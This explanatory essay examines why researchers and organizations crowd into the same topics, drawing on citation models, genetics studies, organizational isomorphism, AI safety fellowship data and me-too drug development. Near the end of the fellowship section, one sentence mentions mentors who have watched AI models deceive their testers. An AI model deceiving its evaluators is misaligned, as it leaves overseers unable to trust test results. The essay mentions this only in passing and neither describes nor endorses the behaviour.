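In the ten-group example, each newcomer made niche A less attractive. Citations can instead make a topic more attractive as it gets busier, because more people might cite a paper on it. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, works out what happens when some researchers choose topics for this reason.

In one of his examples, every researcher can write a paper on topic X or topic Y. Two thirds of them would write the more valuable paper on X, and the other third on Y. Half of all researchers simply write their more valuable paper. The other half want citations, and a paper's citations equal its value multiplied by the share of later researchers who work on its topic. If q is the value of a researcher's paper on a topic and M is that topic's share of researchers, a citation-seeker writes on Y only when

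q_Y × M_Y > q_X × M_X.

Suppose a third of researchers initially work on Y. A paper on Y then has to be more than twice as valuable as the same person's paper on X to earn more citations. Some citation-seekers whose better idea is on Y therefore write on X, which reduces Y's share to 28%. Now a paper on Y has to be 2.6 times as valuable, so a few more people leave. Y's share settles at 25%, where a paper on Y has to be three times as valuable. By then, half of the citation-seekers whose better idea was on Y have switched to X.

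The damage depends heavily on how many people seek citations. Changing that share in Olszewski's example gives these results:

| Share of researchers who seek citations | Share working on Y | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% |
| Half | 25% | 3% |
| Three quarters | 17% | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 8% | 14% |

The loss is small at first because the first to switch are people whose two papers are almost equally good. As Y empties, people whose paper in Y is much better than their other one also leave.

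Researchers who want citations may also rush into a topic before a breakthrough. In Olszewski's model, they enter as soon as they expect one, because they expect later arrivals to cite them. More of them may enter when the breakthrough first seems likely than when it happens. They would all be responding to the same forecast, but an outsider would see no event that explained the sudden growth.

Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, tested for a reward of this kind in genetics, using 857,025 papers from 1980 to 2018. To measure a gene's importance separately from its popularity, they counted the diseases that genome-wide surveys had linked to it. After they controlled for this count, the journal and year, the type of disease and the lead scientist, papers on less-studied genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year, about 7% of the average of 2.85.

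They also tried to isolate the effect of crowding by comparing genes that have a counterpart in mice, and so are easier to study, with genes that have none. The resulting estimate is too large to believe. It implies that a paper loses 7 to 11 citations a year by choosing an understudied gene, when the average paper receives fewer than three. A mouse counterpart may attract citations in other ways, for instance by making further experiments possible, in which case the method overstates the effect of crowding.

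Lowery and colleagues found that senior scientists and those who work inside the NIH study less crowded genes. That fits the idea that scientists who are still building their careers gravitate towards popular topics, though senior scientists differ from junior ones in many other ways. The group's model also suggests a reason to tolerate some crowding. Citations can keep researchers on a topic after bad news has made it unpromising. But if scientists were rewarded only when a line of work succeeded, they would bear a lot of risk and be tempted to leave the effort to others, and too few might then do any research at all.

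### How an early lead turns into a wave

A field with many researchers also produces more evidence about itself. In Baccara, Levy and Razin's *Research Waves* (2024), most researchers can end up in one field even though everyone sees that evidence. In an information cascade, by contrast, newcomers don't see the evidence that earlier entrants had.

The model has two fields, A and B, each of which is either viable or a dead end. Scientists decide when to enter a field and cannot leave it. Their salaries and promotions depend on how likely other people think their field is to be viable. A starts out more likely to be viable than B. News about a field arrives faster when more people work in it.

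What happens next depends on the kind of news. In some fields the only decisive news is bad, as when a new drug moves through trials and keeps its promise unless a serious side effect appears. If p is the chance that the field is viable and λ is the rate at which news would arrive, then as long as nothing goes wrong

dp/dt = λp(1 − p).

In other fields, only a breakthrough is decisive news. Each year without one is discouraging, and the same formula applies with a minus sign.

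Suppose A starts at 60% and B at 50%, λ is 0.3 a year in A, and nobody works in B. If only bad news is possible and none arrives, A reaches 73% after two years while B remains at 50%. Anyone still deciding has a stronger reason to choose A, and when she joins, news about A will arrive even faster. Baccara and colleagues show that everyone eventually joins A unless it fails early. If everyone does, nobody learns whether B is just as good.

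If only breakthroughs count and none arrives, A falls to 45% after two years. B overtakes it after about 16 months, although nobody has learned anything about B. In this case the model can produce a surge into A and a later one into B. The second surge is never larger than the first, and some scientists may wait indefinitely for news without joining either.

A funder would need to know which kind of field it is funding. If only bad news is decisive, a grant can send the whole wave of scientists into B instead of A, but it cannot get them to explore both. Well-designed grants can get scientists to split between the two in fields where breakthroughs are decisive. The clear-cut results depend on the assumption that scientists cannot change fields, which Baccara and colleagues made partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

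### How cautious research can spread through students

Research can become more cautious even if no individual scientist does. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues this in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), which treats research groups as a population that reproduces. Successful groups train students, who start groups that work in the same way. Risky research can help a group grow by producing a spectacular result. But students can continue a reliable line of work more easily than they can repeat their teacher's lucky breakthrough.

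In an invented example, a cautious group trains two students who hope to lead groups of their own, and a risky group trains three on average. If every student succeeds, risky groups grow from half of the field to 88% in five generations. If instead 80% of the cautious groups' students succeed but only 40% of the risky groups' do, each cautious group leaves 1.6 successors and each risky group 1.2, so risky groups fall from half of the field to 19% over the same period.

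O'Connor's argument is theoretical, but research on genes gives some evidence that unusual work is harder to build a career on. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to later lead a laboratory. Those who worked on moderately popular genes did almost as well as those who worked on the most popular ones. If these career effects drive the pattern, urging established scientists to be bold will achieve little unless their students can also find jobs.

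### What it costs to change direction

Scientists seldom move far from their research topics on their own. A study described in RPI's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017) found that few leave their original focus, those who leave do so gradually, and even their new interests tend to include favourite topics from earlier in their careers.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. He used calls in which the NIH invites applications on a topic it has chosen. The calls differ in how much money they offer, and scientists differ in how close their current work is to the topic. Myers compared how applications fall with distance from the topic and rise with money to estimate how much more a funder must offer to draw scientists further from their current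 work. For example, if moving a call one step further away halved the number of applicants, and doubling the money raised the number by a quarter, the funder would have to double the money a little over three times, to more than eight times the original sum, to make up for that step.

Those figures only illustrate the method, but Myers did find that it is expensive to get scientists to change direction. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) emphasizes this cost, since even a small change required a substantial amount of money. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants may have been productive enough to make up for the extra cost.

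Scientists have good reason to demand a premium for changing topics. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), a study led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, analysed papers and patents. It found that new work has less impact the further its author has moved from earlier topics, as Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reports. Larger moves were also less likely to lead to publication and had less effect on the market. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and types of funding.

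The team also found substantial penalties when events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed researchers out of their old areas or drew them into new ones. This makes it less convincing to explain the penalties by supposing that struggling scientists are the ones who move, although many people who took up COVID-19 research probably worked in unusual haste.

Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* reports a more hopeful view. One scientist took research by Jia as encouraging evidence that changing direction can lead to greater success. Jia says future studies could look at unsuccessful changes. Until they do, the results may overstate the average scientist's chances of succeeding after a switch.

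Moving can also hurt the person who moves while benefiting everyone else. In the ten-group example, free entry left nine groups in A and one in B. Suppose one group leaves A, and inexperience halves its chance of success in B from 10% to 5%. The move still adds 4.5 to the total value of B, while A loses only 1.7. The combined value would rise even if the penalty were 80%. But the group's own expected credit would drop from 10.7 to about 4.8, so it would stay in A unless someone made up the difference.

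Rewarding scientists for taking risks may not be enough to make up the difference. The philosopher Michael Weisberg simulated herding in research and found that such rewards helped only a little. The NIH has grants for exploratory research, which require no preliminary data, and others for innovative research, but Stoeger and colleagues found that papers from both kinds of grant concentrated on popular genes almost exactly as the rest of the literature did. Those programmes required novelty in general, whereas the calls that Myers studied named a topic. Applicants could meet the novelty requirement by doing something new with a familiar gene, which would not answer a call about a neglected one.

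James Evans, who worked on both studies of chemical networks, proposes rewarding whole groups, as the industrial laboratory Bell Labs once did. Alternatively, he would fund individuals rather than specific projects, which is close to what HHMI does. A scientist with several projects could then risk one of them failing.

### How far this applies to AI safety founders

Most of these findings are about academics who have spent years specializing in one subject, and many of them have permanent jobs. AI safety founders are often young. A biologist who leaves a familiar protein abandons a decade of knowledge, laboratory materials and contacts. Someone who has tested AI models for a year has less to lose, partly because the field's methods can change within months. Hobbhahn thought that many newcomers could do useful safety work after one to six months. If he was right, founders' switching costs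 are much lower than biologists'.

Many founders also have not yet chosen a niche. Myers measured how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change course, but a donor who reaches a founder before she has chosen may need to offer very little. The price probably rises soon after she chooses. Once she has hired specialists, built software for testing models and won the trust of an AI company, she and her staff have more to lose by switching. The timing of a grant may therefore matter as much as its size to a donor who wants to fill neglected niches.

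The pivot penalty held at every career stage, including the earliest, and the results from genetics suggest that people who still have to make a career are drawn more strongly to popular topics. Olszewski's model adds a reason to expect this attraction among founders in particular. He argues that popularity distorts choices more in fields where people are about equally good at every topic than in fields where talents are specialized. A capable generalist who could run either a testing group or a security group gives up little by picking whichever is more popular, while a cryptographer who would do far better work in security will probably go there whatever others do.

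The benefit of working on a popular topic is less clear in AI safety than in genetics. Most safety organizations depend on grants, and an evaluator gains little if fifty other evaluators cite it. Competition for the same grants, staff and model access also makes a niche less attractive, as in the ten-group example. But a donor who already understands testing can judge the next testing proposal quickly, and a founder can hire people earlier organizations trained. These advantages grow with the number of organizations, much as research tools accumulated around the popular genes.

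In simulations by Rzhetsky and colleagues, concentrating on a small area was a good strategy while a field was new but became wasteful as it matured. AI safety may still be young enough for many groups to make progress on the same few problems. If the biomedical pattern holds, though, these groups will become more cautious just as the easy results run out, when spreading out would be more useful.

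## Why do new organizations come to resemble the ones already there?

Besides choosing a subject to work on, a founder decides whether to set up a company or a charity, whom to hire, what to publish and whom to advise. New organizations often make these decisions much as older ones did, a process sociologists call isomorphism. It differs from crowding, because a group that tests AI models and a group that lobbies on AI law may have identical boards and staff structures without competing. But the pressures that make organizations alike in form can also draw them into the same niche.

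The standard account comes from DiMaggio and Powell in their 1983 article *The iron cage revisited*. They saw a paradox in how managers who each try sensibly to improve their own organizations together make those organizations more alike. They identified three ways this happens.

### Three routes to resemblance

Organizations may adopt a feature because somebody they depend on wants it. A legislature can require it, or a funder can fund only groups that have it. DiMaggio and Powell called this coercive isomorphism, though the pressure may be as mild as a question on an application form. If such pressure is at work, organizations that share a funder should resemble one another more than organizations that don't, and they should change at about the time they apply for money or a law takes effect. A group that finds other sources of income should gradually become less like the others.

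In the mimetic route, when nobody can tell what works, a founder may copy the design of an organization that seems to be doing well, either deliberately or by hiring its former staff. If this happens, features should spread from a few visible organizations, including to groups with different funders, and should spread fastest where results are hardest to judge. Some newcomers should even copy features they have no use for, such as a policy team in a group with no policy work.

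The third route, which DiMaggio and Powell called normative, is professional training. People who studied together or belong to the same professional network share ideas about what good work looks like and take those ideas with them when they change jobs. If this route explains the resemblance, founders with similar backgrounds, such as two alumni of one programme, should build similar organizations even if they have different funders and have never seen each other's plans.

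*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) statistically combined the results of many studies. It found strong support for the mimetic route and mixed support for the other two. It also found that conforming tended to bring organizations symbolic benefits, such as a better reputation, but not substantive ones, such as lower costs.

The strong result for copying needs some care because researchers often measure mimetic pressure by how many organizations, or how many large and successful ones, had already adopted a practice. A practice that each organization adopts for its own good reasons will also be common among earlier adopters, so this measure can mistake separate responses to the same circumstances for imitation. An experiment can avoid this problem. In *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues asked public employees to choose between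 two systems that performed equally well, so merit could not explain a preference for either. The employees tended to prefer whichever system had coercive, mimetic or normative pressure behind it. But because the systems were equally good, the employees lost nothing by going along with the pressure, whereas a founder who copies an unsuitable design has to work with it.

Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that sociologists have concentrated on convergence and neglected how institutions diverge. Anyone looking for isomorphism in a young field can easily do the same, collecting examples of features that spread and missing the organizations that never adopted them.

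### How early organizations make later ones easier to found

Organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations as biologists study populations of animals, think that the first few entrants to a niche make it more attractive to the next, unlike those in the ten-group example. The first organization dedicated to testing AI models had to explain to donors, AI companies and recruits what such an organization was for, while the fifth could point to the other four as examples.

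Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, sets out the theory, which he helped to develop. A kind of organization gains legitimacy when people come to take it for granted as the natural way of doing something. Each new organization adds less legitimacy than the last, since a fiftieth example hardly makes a familiar kind more familiar. But each adds more competition than the last, because the number of possible rivalries grows faster than the number of organizations. Ten organizations form 45 pairs of possible rivals, and twenty form 190. So the founding rate should rise while legitimacy is the stronger force and fall once competition overtakes it.

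Ecologists call the number of organizations in a population its density, and the theory density dependence. A simple equation for the founding rate λ, with N organizations in existence, is

λ(N) = exp(a + bN − cN²).

Here b measures how much each existing organization helps the next, c measures how strongly they compete, and a sets the rate when there are none. The rate peaks where b − 2cN = 0, so

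N = b / 2c.

Suppose a = 0, b = 0.08 and c = 0.001. The turning point is then 0.08 / 0.002, or 40 organizations.

| Organizations in existence | Expected foundings per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 |

The population keeps growing after the turning point, only more slowly, and it stops growing when closures match foundings.

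Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the theory on American labour unions. They reconstructed the histories of national unions from 1836 to 1985 and identified 479 foundings, leaving out unions formed by mergers or by factions that broke away from older ones. Their equation used the logarithm of N in place of the linear term, which gives

λ = N^0.423 × exp(−0.000021N²) × (the effect of other conditions).

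This curve peaks at √(0.423 / 0.000042), or about 100 unions. With 100 unions, workers founded new ones about twice as fast as with 10. By 1954 there were 211 unions, the highest number ever reached, and competition had lowered the founding rate to roughly what it had been with 20. The pattern held when Hannan and Freeman allowed for immigration, changes between historical periods, and various economic measures, though few of the economic measures covered the crucial early decades.

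Hannan and Freeman also found that the founding rate rose with the number of unions founded in the previous year, up to about fifteen, and then fell. Delacroix and Carroll had seen a similar pattern among newspapers in Argentina and Ireland, and suggested that would-be founders treat a burst of new organizations as a sign that the time is right, which would be imitation. But union founders in consecutive years may instead have been responding to the same favorable conditions.

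According to Carroll, the overwhelming majority of tests on other populations support the theory, and critics mostly accept that the curve exists but dispute what it means. Some sociologists object that ecologists infer legitimacy from the number of organizations instead of measuring it. The objection is fair, because the early rise has other possible causes, including one that Hannan and Freeman mention themselves. If only insiders know how to run a certain kind of organization, people can learn only in existing ones, and the number of foundings will grow with the number of people who have worked in them. Archibald (2008), in *The Impact of Density Dependence, Sociopolitical Legitimation and Competitive Intensity*, also found that accounting for sources of legitimacy other than the number of organizations better explained how self-help groups formed in the United States. A law that refers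 to outside evaluators, for example, could make them respectable while only a handful exist.

The theory also fails to explain why some populations later collapse. The number of American carmakers fell from almost 350 in about 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945, a far steeper drop than the basic model can produce. Evaluation organizations are too few and too young for anyone to estimate where their curve would turn.

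A founder who picks a familiar kind of organization because donors will understand it does save herself trouble, but choices like hers can still lead to crowding. In the ten-group example, the tenth group preferred niche B by only 0.3 units. If the trouble of explaining unfamiliar work to donors had made niche B worth even 1 unit less to it, it would have joined the other nine.

### Whom newcomers copy

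A founder who decides to copy still has to choose a model. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, studied a choice of this kind in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, in which the buyer had to pick an investment bank as its adviser. They distinguished three ways of imitating:

- Frequency imitation means doing what the largest number of others have done.
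- Trait imitation means doing what large or successful organizations do.
- Outcome imitation means doing what seems to have worked for others.

All three kinds of imitation occurred, independently of one another. But companies copied on the basis of outcomes only when those outcomes were very conspicuous. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation, but only some forms of the other two kinds.

Hiring a bank is a more routine decision than founding an organization, so the findings may not carry over. If they do, outcome imitation should be rare in AI safety, because people can seldom tell whether a project has prevented any harm. A founder can much more easily see that many groups publish model evaluations, or that the best-known ones do. With frequency imitation, each founder who copies the most common design also makes it more common, so later founders become more likely to copy it. The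 result can look like a cascade, but imitators may be doing what is usual without inferring anything from other people's choices.

The three kinds of copying would respond differently to new information. If somebody published convincing evidence that a well-known programme had achieved little, outcome imitators would stop copying it, but trait imitators might continue as long as the organization that ran it remained large and admired.

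### Fitting in and standing apart

An organization that copies its neighbours must compete with all of them, a drawback that the theory of isomorphism tends to leave out. In *To be different, or to be the same*, Deephouse (1999) argued that a company should usually do best somewhere between conforming and differing, because conforming shows that it is legitimate and differing reduces the competition it faces. His study of commercial banks over time supported this.

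As an invented example of the trade-off a founder faces, suppose donors have set aside $10 million for each kind of work and split it equally among everyone they take seriously in that work.

| Type of organization | Chance that donors take it seriously | Organizations sharing the money | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of existing testers | 50% | 5 | $1 million |
| A tester with an unusual specialty | 40% | 2 | $2 million |
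| Something nobody has seen before | 5% | 1 | $0.5 million |

The founder does best with the unusual specialty, which is similar enough to the existing testers' work for donors to understand and has only one rival.

Now suppose the donor gives $2 million to every group it takes seriously, however many there are. The copy can expect $1 million, the specialist $0.8 million and the novel organization $0.1 million. With no competition for money, the founder gains nothing by being different and is safest looking like everyone else. Generous funding can therefore make organizations more alike, even if the donor has no preference for any particular kind of work.

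The benefit of resembling another organization also depends on which one it is. *To Be Different or to Be the Same*, a later test on small companies, found that resembling their peers helped these companies only when they served the same markets as those peers. Resembling the industry leader could also help, but serving the leader's markets might cancel the benefit. By analogy, a small evaluator might gain credibility by adopting a famous one's methods as long as it did not also ask the same AI companies for access, though nobody has tested this.

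### Where AI safety organizations learn their trade

Leicht's account of AI safety policy in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* includes all three of DiMaggio and Powell's routes. A few funders with similar ideas about what makes a good organization decided which ones to start. Recruits came through a few channels, mostly from leading universities in English-speaking countries. Founders also copied blueprints that had worked elsewhere. He argues that, as a result, many groups now do the same mixture of research, public communication and meetings with policymakers, and hold similar views on many subjects. He regards this as the legacy of a strategy that succeeded while few people took AI risk seriously. He relies on his own observation rather than a count, and he cannot show how much each pressure contributed because all three acted on the same organizations at the same time.

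*A genealogy of AI safety* casts some doubt on the simplest funding explanation, that researchers change subject to suit whoever is paying. It compiles 323 events in 18 directions of safety work between 2005 and June 2026, and concludes that money and research attention rarely moved together and that one usually followed the other years later. If the simplest explanation were right, the delay should be shorter.

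Training is better documented than the other two routes. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which pay newcomers to do a project for a few months, usually under an experienced mentor. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay compiled 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships chosen because they could lead directly to a job.

| Programme | People in the dataset | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
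|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

In all, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth went on to another programme at about the same level. One reader replied that some people may need six months to change careers while others need three.

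The sizes of the programmes matter more for resemblance than the number of people who attended several. MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, and GovAI, which specializes in governance, account for about half of the people in the dataset. If shared training makes organizations alike, a few dozen mentors at these two programmes could influence much of the field. But nearly four fifths of the alumni listed only one fellowship, so most did not absorb the same ideas at one programme after another. Those who did attend more than one often stayed within technical work or within governance. Clay counted 13 links between MATS and SPAR, a mentoring programme that also does a lot of technical work, and 13 between GovAI and ERA.

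Clay found people through LinkedIn, where alumni are less likely to mention junior programmes than prestigious ones, so the true share with more than one fellowship is probably higher. He also estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but he did so quickly and without a formal definition of safety work. More importantly, his published figures do not cover what subjects alumni work on, so they show that many people learned in the same places but not whether they went on to do the same things.

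### What the programmes teach

SPAR's project list gives some idea of what newcomers are likely to learn. *SPAR Spring 2026* announced more than 130 projects. About 58 concerned alignment, evaluations and control (ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage). About 45 concerned policy and governance, 21 security, 18 mechanistic interpretability, 11 biosecurity, 7 the philosophy of AI and 6 the welfare of AI systems. These figures add up to about 166, so some projects must appear under more than one heading. SPAR groups evaluations with alignment and control, so the list doesn't show how many participants learn to test models.

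MATS's programme for winter 2027 is more lopsided. *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists more than 30 mentors or teams in the empirical track and only four in the systems security track. The empirical track covers evaluations, control, interpretability and other experimental work. Each stream brings fellows and mentors together around a shared research agenda, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. A newcomer therefore has far more chances to learn experimental work on models than how to protect them from theft.

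Programmes can teach only what their mentors know, and the mentors come from fields where people already work. This could preserve an old division of labour for years even if nobody prefers it, as in O'Connor's account of research groups and their students. To fill a neglected niche, a programme would first have to find a mentor who knows it, perhaps from outside AI safety.

People who go through a training program can found organizations that then help train later participants, as happened with Hobbhahn's testing group, Apollo Research. He took part in MATS before founding Apollo and later became a MATS mentor. "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," he says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and Apollo now runs two of the streams in the program's empirical track. The remark comes from recruitment material, but he is well placed to make it. MATS may have helped by giving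 him colleagues, confidence or an introduction to a donor, so the remark doesn't show that he got the idea of testing models there.

MATS now also has a "Founding and Field-Building" track for people launching organizations, with founders and chief executives among the mentors. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists other programmes for founders: Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, the Constellation Incubator and BlueDot Incubator Week.

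Founders who learn from the heads of existing organizations will probably pick up their habits, such as how to write a proposal, choose a board or recruit staff, which would make new organizations more alike in form. It would not necessarily put them in the same niche, since the mentors in the MATS track include people from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and Eleos, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Such a programme could even spread founders across niches, because it reaches them while they can still easily change direction, and its staff, unlike any single founder, can see what the whole group is planning.

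### Shared training or sound agreement?

Even a complete record of what alumni do would not show that training had made them alike, because the programme may have selected people who were already alike. Suppose 40% of the applicants to a fellowship want to test AI models. The selectors favour people who have run experiments, so 60% of those admitted want to do this work, and a year later 65% of alumni are doing it. Of the 25-point gap between applicants and alumni, selection would account for 20 points and the programme for only 5.

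A programme could distinguish selection from influence fairly cheaply by asking applicants what they hope to work on, then following those it admits and those it narrowly rejects. If the two groups start with similar plans but only the fellows later cluster in their mentors' subjects, the programme has probably influenced them. Where several fellows would be happy with either of two mentors, assigning them at random would give a stronger test.

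This kind of influence may still be sound. A mentor who has watched models deceive their testers knows something a newcomer doesn't, and a fellow who finds the mentor's evidence convincing has good reason to work on testing too. A fellow who adopts the mentor's view without weighing the evidence, and gives up a better-founded view of her own, is herding. Both fellows would have the same line on their CVs and might found the same kind of organization. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask each of them why testing was the right choice and what would persuade her otherwise.

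## What did drug development show about me-too entry?

There are few records of what founders believed before their training. Drug companies leave much better records, because they file patents, register trials and apply for approval, and each step is dated. Economists have used those dates to study whether companies with similar drugs copied one another.

A me-too drug has a similar chemical structure to a drug already on the market, or works in the same way. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (2004) traces the term to at least the 1960s, after US senators had complained about slightly modified versions of existing medicines. DiMasi and Paquette, who wrote the paper, prefer the more neutral "follow-on drug". Drugs that work in the same way form a class and usually act on the same target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug blocks or activates.

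### Why companies make similar drugs

Once one drug works, other companies know that its target matters in the disease, and this removes much of the technical risk. Suppose a company could try an untested target, with a 4% chance of producing a drug that it alone would sell, worth $5 billion. Or it could make the fifth drug for a proven target, with a 15% chance of success and a fifth of a market worth $10 billion. The expected values are

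0.04 × $5 billion = $200 million

0.15 × $2 billion = $300 million,

so it makes the fifth drug. If three quarters of that drug's sales would otherwise have gone to the first four, most of its reward is business stealing, and it adds only about $75 million of new value.

In LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a biotech investor writes that he has never heard an entrepreneur propose a second-in-class product. Entrepreneurs expect their drugs to be more potent, safer or easier to take, and they usually learn otherwise only from larger trials, 5 to 10 years after starting their companies.

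As a result, drug development is heavily concentrated on a small share of targets. At the end of 2024, 37 targets had at least 50 drugs each in development, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2025). They made up 2% of all targets but a quarter of the pipeline, counting a drug once for each target it acts on. Citeline (2026), a company that tracks drug development, counted 307 drugs in development as of January 2026 that were aimed at EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers, and 297 aimed at the GLP-1 receptor, the target of the new obesity drugs.

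Citeline also found companies working on 2,117 targets, more than ever, but only 41 of them were new in 2025, the fewest in at least two decades. The count of 41 may be too low. L.E.K. used Citeline's database a year earlier and counted about 30 new targets for 2024, while Citeline now shows 72 for that year. L.E.K. and Citeline may define a new target differently, but if companies are slow to disclose their targets, the count for 2025 will rise too.

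### Race or imitation?

DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, concluded that companies developing me-too drugs were mostly racing one another. They were testing an assumption common among critics, that companies wait for a drug to succeed and then copy it. They compared when work on each me-too drug began with when regulators approved the first drug in its class. A project already under way before the approval cannot have been a response to it. The drug industry's trade association partly funded the study, though DiMasi and Faden say they conducted it independently.

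The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (2009), where DiMasi worked, had already announced similar findings. Since the early 1990s, 87% of followers had been in clinical studies before the first drug won approval. Nearly one in three had entered clinical testing before the first drug did, and about half had a patent filed before it, so these followers had been ahead at an earlier stage but were approved later.

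In an earlier study, DiMasi and Paquette identified 72 drug classes whose first drug won US approval between 1960 and 1998, and 235 follower drugs in those classes approved by the end of 2003.

| When regulators approved the first drug | Followers already synthesized | Followers already tested in people | Followers already in late-stage (phase III) trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 3% |
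| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 67% |

Each percentage is based on 12 to 42 drugs. In the 1960s and 1970s most followers did start after the first drug's approval, so the critics may have been right about that period.

The later rows probably exaggerate the change. DiMasi and Paquette put the average time from discovery to approval at 10 to 15 years, so a company that began copying a drug approved in 1997 would have reached the market in about 2007 at the earliest. Because they stopped counting in 2003, they could hardly have found late imitators in the most recent classes, whereas followers of a 1965 drug had almost four decades to appear in the data.

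DiMasi and Paquette reply that companies have little reason to join a class that already has several competitors. But a later Tufts study, which Mezher (2015) reported in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, fits the objection. In classes that opened between 2005 and 2011, 90% of the later drugs had reached clinical trials before the first approval. The figure for 1998 to 2011 was 66%, so it must have been below that for the older classes, which latecomers had had more time to join.

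The shortage of late imitators in the data doesn't change the conclusion about the drugs that started early, because a drug that entered trials before the leader did was not a copy of the leader's success.

### Which date counts as the leader's success?

The timing test depends on when success became visible, and approval is a late date to use for that. Companies learn about rivals years earlier from patents, conference talks and trial results. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022) point out in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* that federal reporting requirements make it impossible to develop a drug in secret. A company that started three years before the leader's approval may still have been imitating the leader's decision to start.

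Whether the development of drugs against TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, looks like a race or imitation depends on which dates are used. Several companies already had such drugs when Roche's looked promising in a mid-stage trial, so the dates when work began point to a race. But much of the money arrived after Roche's result. Owl Posting's *The ballad of TIGIT* lists the deals that followed in 2020 and 2021. Gilead paid $175 million up front and invested another $200 million in the company that owned one of the drugs, Novartis paid $300 million for a share in developing another, and GSK paid $625 million for a third drug.

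Even a company that invests after a trial result is not necessarily herding, because the result is public evidence that the company may sensibly act on. The timing test can therefore rule out imitation of a particular event, but it cannot prove imitation.

Drug developers may also have started similar projects at the same time because they were all waiting for the same science to mature. For drugs approved in the US between 2010 and 2014, *Timelines of translational science* estimated when research on the underlying technology had matured. Clinical trials began after that point for 35 of 53 first-in-class drugs and 37 of 49 followers.

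### PD-1 and the companies that came later

PD-1 is a protein on immune cells that restrains them when it binds to PD-L1, a protein that some tumours carry. Antibodies that block either protein free the immune cells to attack the tumour. The first PD-1 drugs reached the market in 2014 and changed cancer treatment. By September 2020, ten such antibodies were available in at least one country, and the six available in the US had 67 approvals covering 17 types of cancer (Upadhaya, Neftelinov and colleagues, 2021, *Combinations take centre stage in PD1/PDL1 inhibitor clinical trials*).

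An earlier count put the number of trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs at 4,400, almost three times as many as in 2017. *PD-1 and PD-L1*, a later review, puts the total at 5,683 and the number of successful drugs at sixteen. About four in five active trials in 2020 combined a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug with another treatment, so they were not all testing the same thing.

The trials became much smaller. Those that tested a single drug planned to enrol 854 patients on average in 2014 and 131 in 2020. For combinations, the average fell from 187 to 111. Multiplying these averages by the number of new trials gives the planned total:

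| Year | New trials | Patients they planned to enrol | Average per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 110 | about 48,000 | 435 |
| 2020 (first nine months) | 842 | about 96,000 | 114 |

The number of new trials rose almost eightfold, while the number of patients they sought only doubled. Upadhaya and colleagues suggest that companies may have been selecting patients more precisely, which would be an improvement. But a small trial can reliably detect only a large benefit, and four small trials of similar drugs may leave doctors less certain than one large trial.

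Recruitment for single-drug trials also slowed worldwide in the year to 2020, including by 41% in China, although the pandemic may explain much of the slowdown. Patients were already in short supply before the pandemic. The Cancer Research Institute's *New Report Charts Dramatic Growth in the Global Clinical Trial Landscape* reported that the supply of volunteers appeared to be a major limiting factor. AJMC reported that two officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, called the field the "Wild West" and complained that companies had expanded it with little coordination.

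In January 2026, more than eleven years after the first approvals, Citeline counted 259 drugs in development against PD-1 and 195 against PD-L1, with some overlap. Many of these projects must have started when everyone knew that the approach worked, so a simultaneous race cannot explain them. They also weaken DiMasi and Paquette's argument that companies lose interest once a class has several members. Some of the later drugs are not mere copies, because they are antibodies that block PD-1 and a second target at once.

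### When the whole class fails

In the ten-group example each group failed or succeeded independently. Drugs for one target share a risk, because if the target doesn't matter in the disease, all of them fail. Suppose a target has a 20% chance of being useful, and each drug aimed at a useful target has a 50% chance of working. One drug then succeeds 10% of the time. With five drugs, the chance that at least one works is

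0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%,

and with thirty it is still just under 20%. Five drugs aimed at five different targets with the same odds would give a 41% chance of at least one success.

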